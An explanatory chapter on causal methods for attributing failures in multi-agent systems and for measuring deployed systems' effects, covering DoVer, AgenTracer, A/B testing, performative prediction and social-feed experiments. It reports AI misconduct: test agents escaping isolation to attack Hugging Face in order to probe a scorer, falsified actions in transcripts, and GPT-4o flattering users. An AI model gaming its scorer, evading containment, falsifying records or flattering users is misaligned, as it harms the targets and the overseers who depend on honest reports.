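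Three experts divided the logs, named the agent and step they blamed for each failure, and marked the labels they doubted. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, which are expert judgements about what correcting a step would have done.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. When it did not know the correct answer to the team's question, it had these accuracies, in per cent:

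| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

The whole-log method identified the agent responsible for the failure about half the time. But on the generated teams, all three methods found the step that caused the failure less often than random guessing would. Giving the methods the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy for the step to 25.5 per cent on those teams, but did not improve the whole-log method's. On the longest Magentic-One logs, accuracy for the step was close to zero.

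Reading a Magentic-One log whole took about 17,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and reading it step by step took 88,000. A combination of the two methods first named an agent and then checked only that agent's steps. It used 149,000 tokens and found 12.3 per cent of the decisive steps. The methods were more useful across the whole dataset, where all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

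Some of these failures come from the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One cases and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In 7 of those, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. In one log, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Blaming either one alone makes little sense. GPT-5 agreed with 53 per cent of the clear labels and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. Presentation also affected accuracy. Numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the experts' guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6 to 24 per cent on the Magentic-One logs.

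### Changing a step and running the task again

Every verdict from a log is a prediction about a run that has not happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the alternative in its title. DoVer, the method of Ma and colleagues, carries out that run:

1. Split the log into trials. A new trial begins whenever the team makes a new plan.
2. Have a language model suggest the faulty step in each trial.
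3. Turn the suggestion into an edit of the orchestrator's plan or of its instruction to another agent.
4. Restore the team's saved state just before that step, make the edit and let the team continue. Do this three times.

A suggestion is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, it is partially validated when at least two runs follow the edit and get more than 20 per cent further through the task's milestones. It is refuted when at least two runs follow the edit but do not get that much further. Any other result is inconclusive, usually because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. The first three rows below are research questions for Magentic-One, and the last is a set of maths problems for another team.

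| Tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (maths) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

One refuted suggestion was that the team failed because the browsing agent did not find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the team failed again.

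Inconclusive cases can reveal what an agent is unable to do. In one, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for doing so and scrolled down a single screen. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive. Labeling a single step as the error would not have revealed that the cause was a missing ability.

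DoVer may refute a suggestion that correctly identifies an error. If DoVer corrected only the flight in the trip example, the hotel would still be wrong and the run would fail. DoVer would then treat the failure as evidence against a correct diagnosis, unless it counted the corrected flight as progress.

Reruns also take a lot of computation and engineering work. Testing the 99 edits in the second row took 297 runs for 25 failures, or about twelve runs per failure. The software that runs the agents must save its full state at every step. The published Who&When logs did not contain enough information for reruns, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures. Adding state saving to the two systems took considerable engineering work.

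*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns only to prepare training data. A language model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step of a failed run, and the agents continue from there. If they fail again, the program corrects the second step instead, and so on until a run succeeds. The step corrected in that run becomes the label. A run of 50 steps could need 50 reruns. The program also adds errors to steps in successful runs and keeps the cases where the agents then fail.

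The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 2,000 of these examples. It earned half its reward for naming the right agent and half for how close it came to the right step:

reward for the step = exp(−(predicted step − labelled step)² / 2)

A prediction that is off by one step gets 0.61 of the full reward, and one that is off by two gets 0.14. Once trained, the model reads a new log once and needs no reruns.

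Without the correct answer, it found 20.7 per cent of the decisive steps in the 58 Magentic-One logs, against 19.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the general models. That is a lead of one log. On the generated teams it was slightly behind, at 37.3 per cent against 38.8. The result is still impressive for a model that is probably far smaller and cheaper to run. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing teams by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent, whereas criticism from GPT-4.1 often made them worse.

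### Luck and rival repairs

Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can succeed even if the edit was useless. If a team succeeds with probability p on each rerun, the probability of at least two successes in three is

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.3 this is 0.216, so DoVer would validate a useless edit more than one time in five. A good edit that raises p to 0.5 would pass only half the time.

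The main DoVer experiments lack an obvious control, which is to restart from the same step without the edit. This matters most for the maths problems. The team of agents solved 91 per cent of them at the first attempt, so some of the 49 per cent success rate may come from trying again. How much is unclear, because failed problems are presumably harder than average. On the harder GAIA questions, two methods that criticised the finished run and then revised the answer or continued for another round rescued none of 26 failures. This suggests that luck matters less there, although neither method restarted from the middle of the run.

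AgenTracer's labels have a related weakness, because its published procedure tries each correction once and stops at the first success. Suppose the real error is at step 21, and the run has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck after each useless correction to an earlier step. The probability that the procedure wrongly labels one of the first 20 steps is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

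*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares distributions of outcomes instead of single runs. It resamples a step from the same agent, much as other researchers resampled sentences of a model's reasoning, and measures how far the distribution shifts. For example, if 10 per cent of reruns succeed with the original step and 60 per cent with a fresh one, the original step lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points. The method must also resample every later step in both groups, or the luck of those steps would be counted as part of the original step's effect. This test differs slightly from DoVer's, because the same agent may repeat its mistake on a fresh attempt, whereas an outside correction would not. So far the evidence that the method finds the right step comes from artificial cases with known causes.

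More reruns do not help if any of several corrections would fix the failure. Magentic-One often abandons a plan and tries another, and Ma and colleagues found more than one such attempt in 9 of their 14 uncertain cases. In one log, the team first looked for a web page by scrolling and later by using a calendar, and made a separate mistake each time. Correcting either attempt might have produced the answer. The "earliest error" rule selects the scrolling mistake, but only by convention. An engineer may prefer to fix the calendar mistake if that is easier or if it occurs in more runs.

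### Dividing an effect among agents

When several agents contribute to a failure, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the blame among them. It considers every order in which the agents could be corrected and averages how much each agent's correction improves the result. In the trip example, whichever booking is corrected second turns failure into success, so each agent gets half the blame.

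The same shares can describe the opposite situation:

| Correction | Trip: both repairs needed | Web search: either repair enough |
|---|---|---|
| First error only | fails | succeeds |
| Second error only | fails | succeeds |
| Both errors | succeeds | succeeds |
| Share of each error | ½ | ½ |

An engineer who saw only the shares would not know whether to make one repair or two.

An agent's action also affects the outcome by changing what other agents do. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the effect that passes through a chosen group of those agents. The original action stays the same, the chosen agents behave as they would have if it had been different, and the remaining agents repeat what they did. This resembles a path-specific effect, with agents in place of the variables along the path.

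Triantafyllou and colleagues build on this idea in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024). They separate the part of an action's effect that passes through all agents' later decisions from a part that concerns the environment's response, then divide the first part among individual agents.

Suppose a planner gives the wrong date for another trip, at a total cost to the customer of £600. The planner has bought a useless £100 museum ticket itself, and the flight and hotel agents have booked for the date they received. A simulation keeps the planner's mistake but lets some of the other agents act as if the date had been right:

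| Agents acting on the right date | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £600 | £0 |
| Flight agent | £500 | £100 |
| Hotel agent | £400 | £200 |
| Both | £100 | £500 |

One correct booking is of limited use without the other, so the savings from correcting each agent alone add up to less than £500. Correcting the flight agent saves £100 if it is done before correcting the hotel agent and £300 if it is done after, an average of £200. The average for the hotel agent is £300. Together these averages make £500, so £500 of the planner's £600 effect passes through the other two agents and £100 does not.

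These shares divide up an effect and don't assign blame. Both agents did what the planner told them to do. Whether the hotel agent deserves any blame depends on whether its job included checking the date with the customer, and reruns can't show whether it did.

The calculation also depends on what each agent would have done in that particular episode. *Agent-Specific Effects* shows that data alone cannot generally determine this, but that adding an assumption called noise monotonicity is enough. Roughly, the assumption is that the possible results of each event have a fixed order, and that a higher random draw never leads to a result earlier in that order, whatever the agents do.

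### What the evidence of a motive was in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the tasks' automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

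The investigators' evidence for this was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. According to these records, the agents already had a way to work out the expected answers. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, which would have made more answers of little use. OpenAI had not included such a check. One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its task.

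The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in model credits. They could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. These assistants made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately misled the investigators.

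Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained actions that agents had falsified. Every case found was a small test. METR could not question the model behind the other 95 per cent or so of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack.

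## Measuring what a deployed system does to its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

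Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, which score a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users of a new version with users who keep the old one, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticises the company for not testing for such a likely failure and for overruling the experts who noticed it.

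### What the A/B test estimated

Because the company assigns versions at random, the test estimates

E[approval | do(new version)] − E[approval | do(old version)]

OpenAI's accounts give no figures for this difference, but even a perfect estimate would have missed the harm. Flattery can please a user and also lead to a bad decision:

new version → flattery → approval

new version → flattery → bad decision

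In a test that records only approval, the flattery looks like an improvement. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Heavier use is ambiguous too, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

The update also used the ratings in training, by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in an A/B test, even if its answers haven't improved.

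This explanation is plausible but tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Testing each change separately cannot reveal a problem that appears only when changes are combined, and testing every combination of the three requires eight versions of the model. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation more directly.

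Testing for sycophancy can be simple. An experimenter could ask a model each factual question twice, claiming to believe the opposite answer the second time, and count how often the model agrees both times. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

### Retraining on data the system has changed

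In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Those changes can affect later models as well as users, through a feedback loop. If people grow used to flattery and start rating frank answers lower, training on their ratings will make the next model flatter more.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In causal terms, it is the distribution under do(θ). Retraining then follows the rule

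θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

Their example of a biased coin also works for an invented recommender that predicts whether users will click on a political post. Half the users are keen on politics (X = 1) and half are not (X = −1):

- predicted click rate = 0.5 + θX
- actual click rate = 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.25θX

The last term is the recommender's influence. When it expects keen users to click, it shows them more politics, and they become keener. Retraining to match the latest click rates gives θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.25θₜ. The first model learns from data collected before any recommender existed, so its θ is 0.2. For keen users, the results are:

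| Model | Predicted click rate | Click rate after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 76.25% |
| Third | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| Stable | 76.67% | 76.67% |

The error shrinks by three quarters with each retraining, so an engineer would see a model that keeps getting more accurate. The model eventually becomes performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces no longer changes it. By then the recommender has raised the click rate among keen users by 6.67 percentage points and lowered it among other users by the same amount.

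Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

A stable model accurately predicts the behaviour of users it has influenced, but this accuracy does not show how much it changed them. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework leaves out the case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deployment. To measure that effect here, the company would need a group of users without the recommender, whose click rate would stay at 70 per cent.

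The model with θ = 0.4 has the lowest average squared error after deployment, at 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the stable model. It predicts that keen users will click 90 per cent of the time, and they then click 80 per cent of the time. Its predictions are exaggerated, but they push both groups towards more extreme behaviour, which is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not find this model because each round treats the latest data as given.

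### Learners that profit from changing their own inputs

Some training methods may produce learners that improve their scores by changing the data they will receive later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests for detecting such learners. The paper does not treat every such change as bad. A collision alarm, for example, changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

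In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice, which it cannot observe:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. The agent is trained to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it learns to cooperate, it fails the test, because it is benefiting from its influence on its own future situation.

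Agents with ordinary training almost always passed the test. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains a group of agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so the procedure copied them, although no agent had been trained to look ahead.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any population. In those runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent usually repeats its last action, so cooperating tends to coincide with the higher rewards that come from having cooperated before. The agent's current policy is a confounder because it affects both its previous and present choices.

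Running a series of A/B tests and keeping the winning version each time is similar to population-based training. Suppose every version of a recommender trains only on immediate clicks, but each test lasts a month. A version that happens to change users' interests in the first week, so that they click more in the fourth, has an advantage. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that limiting what a system trains on is not enough if people select systems by longer-term results.

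Their remedy is to rotate the agents through several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation goes to the next agent. This brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training in most conditions, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and replacement at every step. The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users.

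### When one group's treatment affects the other

A/B tests usually assume that the version one person gets does not affect anyone else's results. When it does, there is interference between the groups.

Suppose a delivery company has enough couriers for 100 orders a day, and two randomly chosen groups of customers normally receive 50 each. The company tests a new dispatch policy that serves the treated group first. This moves 5 orders from the control group to the treated group, so the treated group receives 55 orders and the control group 45, an apparent gain of 22 per cent. But the total is still 100. If the company extended the policy to everyone, nobody would have priority and the gain would vanish. Adding more customers to the test would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

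Interference can also hide a real effect. If users with a new feed share its angriest posts with friends in the control group, both groups become angrier and the difference between them shrinks. The difference can also shrink when both versions learn from the same data, because the control version then trains on behaviour the new version caused.

One solution is to randomise whole regions. The company gives some towns the new policy and others the old one, and compares total orders. If couriers stay in their own towns, the 5 orders can no longer move between the groups, and the test correctly shows no gain.

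The cost is precision, because customers in the same town share its weather, wages and restaurants. If each town has m customers and the correlation between the results of two customers in the same town is ρ, then N customers are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

customers assigned individually. With 20 towns of 500 customers and a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 customers are worth about 1,670. With so few towns, chance may also put most of the richer ones in the same group. Pairing similar towns before assigning them reduces this risk.

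A switchback design randomises time periods instead. For example, a coin toss might decide which policy the whole town uses for each two-hour period. Comparing a town with itself removes the permanent differences between towns, but the effects of one policy can carry over into the next period. If couriers take half an hour to get back into position after a change of policy, the first quarter of each two-hour period reflects the previous policy. The measured effect will then average three quarters of the true effect, or half of it if the periods last one hour.

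The company could discard the first half hour of each period, but it would lose a quarter of its data. Longer periods reduce the problem but leave fewer to compare. Two weeks contain 168 two-hour periods but only 14 one-day periods. Switchbacks suit dispatch because couriers can get back into position quickly. They are a poor way to test whether a feed changes political opinions, since people do not return to their old opinions when the feed switches back.

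### Experiments on social media feeds

Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform when an algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) investigated the algorithm's other effects. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

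The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the ratings normally vary:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
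| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm therefore increased the time people spent on Twitter while choosing political tweets they wanted less. This resembles the GPT-4o case, except that here the researchers asked about the outcome the platform's measure left out.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that chose the less hostile tweet whenever two were equally wanted greatly reduced this hostility without showing users more from their own side.

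Milli and colleagues did not change anyone's feed, so their study measures reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in opinion. The algorithm also influences the comparison feed, because over time it affects whom people follow and what they write, and both determine which recent tweets a user sees.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed people's feeds without the platform's help. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered posts as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to opponents and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

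The details below come from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. Each had its own randomly chosen control group, and the changes lasted seven days, after three days without any. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100, both in the feed and in a survey afterwards. The table shows differences from the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

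| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger (0 to 100), asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

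Because the researchers changed only the ranking and assigned the changes at random, this is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the intervals for the later survey nearly reach zero. The effect also doesn't rise in proportion to exposure, since removing 91 per cent of hostile posts changed warmth by about as much as adding 23 per cent. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics, so they may have had more influence than the average post.

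Piccardi and colleagues compare each change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But participants answered the last survey the day after the experiment ended, so the effect could have faded within weeks. The effects on anger and sadness were already undetectable in that survey.

The effect on engagement is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the preprint, they liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, but neither this difference nor the difference in time spent was statistically significant. If less hostile feeds do reduce engagement, a platform that judges its ranking by engagement would reject them.

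With so few participants among X's millions of users, one participant's feed was unlikely to affect another's. For the same reason, the experiment could not show what would happen if X changed everybody's feed. Writers might post hostile material less often because it no longer found an audience, which could make the effect much larger. Milli and colleagues raise the same limitation about a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which found that the ranking algorithms did not significantly affect hostility between parties.

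### Estimating changes in preferences before deployment

A field experiment exposes people to the system under test. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating first how a new recommender would change its users. A causal influence diagram can show that an incentive to change preferences is possible, and their method is meant to show how far preferences would move:

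1. Train a network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. From each user's history, it estimates their current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice.
2. Let the new recommender pick the next list of items, and have the network simulate what the user would choose.
3. Add this choice to the user's history, estimate the preferences again, and repeat.
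4. Value the chosen items by the preferences the user would have had without the new recommender.

The last step needs a benchmark. Carroll and colleagues use two, the preferences users started with and the preferences they would develop if recommendations were random. Neither is ideal, since the first ignores that people's tastes change for good reasons and the second describes a situation no user is in. The researchers therefore treat large departures from these benchmarks as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

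They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A short-sighted recommender maximised immediate engagement, and two others used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, one of them with an objective that also rewarded high values under the two benchmarks. The true scores were:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
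|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without the added terms got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the users' original preferences.

In practice, a company would have only the network's estimates. The network estimated the sum of the three scores at 8.91 for the unrestricted planner and 14.87 for the restricted one, while the true sums were 6.33 and 16.05. It ranked the planners correctly but considerably overestimated the unrestricted one. This may be because the unrestricted planner led users into states that the old records barely covered, a problem that also affects off-policy evaluation.

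The researchers designed the simulated users so that a system would earn more reward by changing their preferences. The method must also assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Real preferences may depend on beliefs about the world that such a simulation leaves out. A company could run a small trial to check the network's predictions of users' behaviour, but nobody can observe the preferences themselves.

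### Slow, indirect and rare effects

To detect slow changes, a company can keep a random group of users on the old version for months. It must withhold any improvements from them and prevent the old version from learning from everyone else's data. People also leave during a long trial. If users who dislike a frank chatbot quit, those who remain will look more satisfied than the original group would have been. The company therefore needs to follow up with everyone it assigned to either version, including those who stopped using the product.

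A deployed system can affect people who don't use it. A chatbot that encourages a man to quit his job also affects his family, but an A/B test records only his ratings. Randomising by region could measure such effects if someone surveyed the residents, though each region would need enough users for a difference to be detectable.

Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company knows what to look for. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who make a disastrous decision from 1 to 2 in 10,000. In a test with 10,000 people in each group, the company would expect one case without the update and two with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 235,000 people per group. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025, the same difference would mean 50,000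 more people making a disastrous decision.

Studying the conversations where harm is most likely would require fewer people. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of its chatbot Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in May 2026. These figures show where sycophancy is common but don't measure its effect on people. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly assign consenting users who want relationship advice to the usual model or a less agreeable one, then ask them and their partners months later how things had gone.
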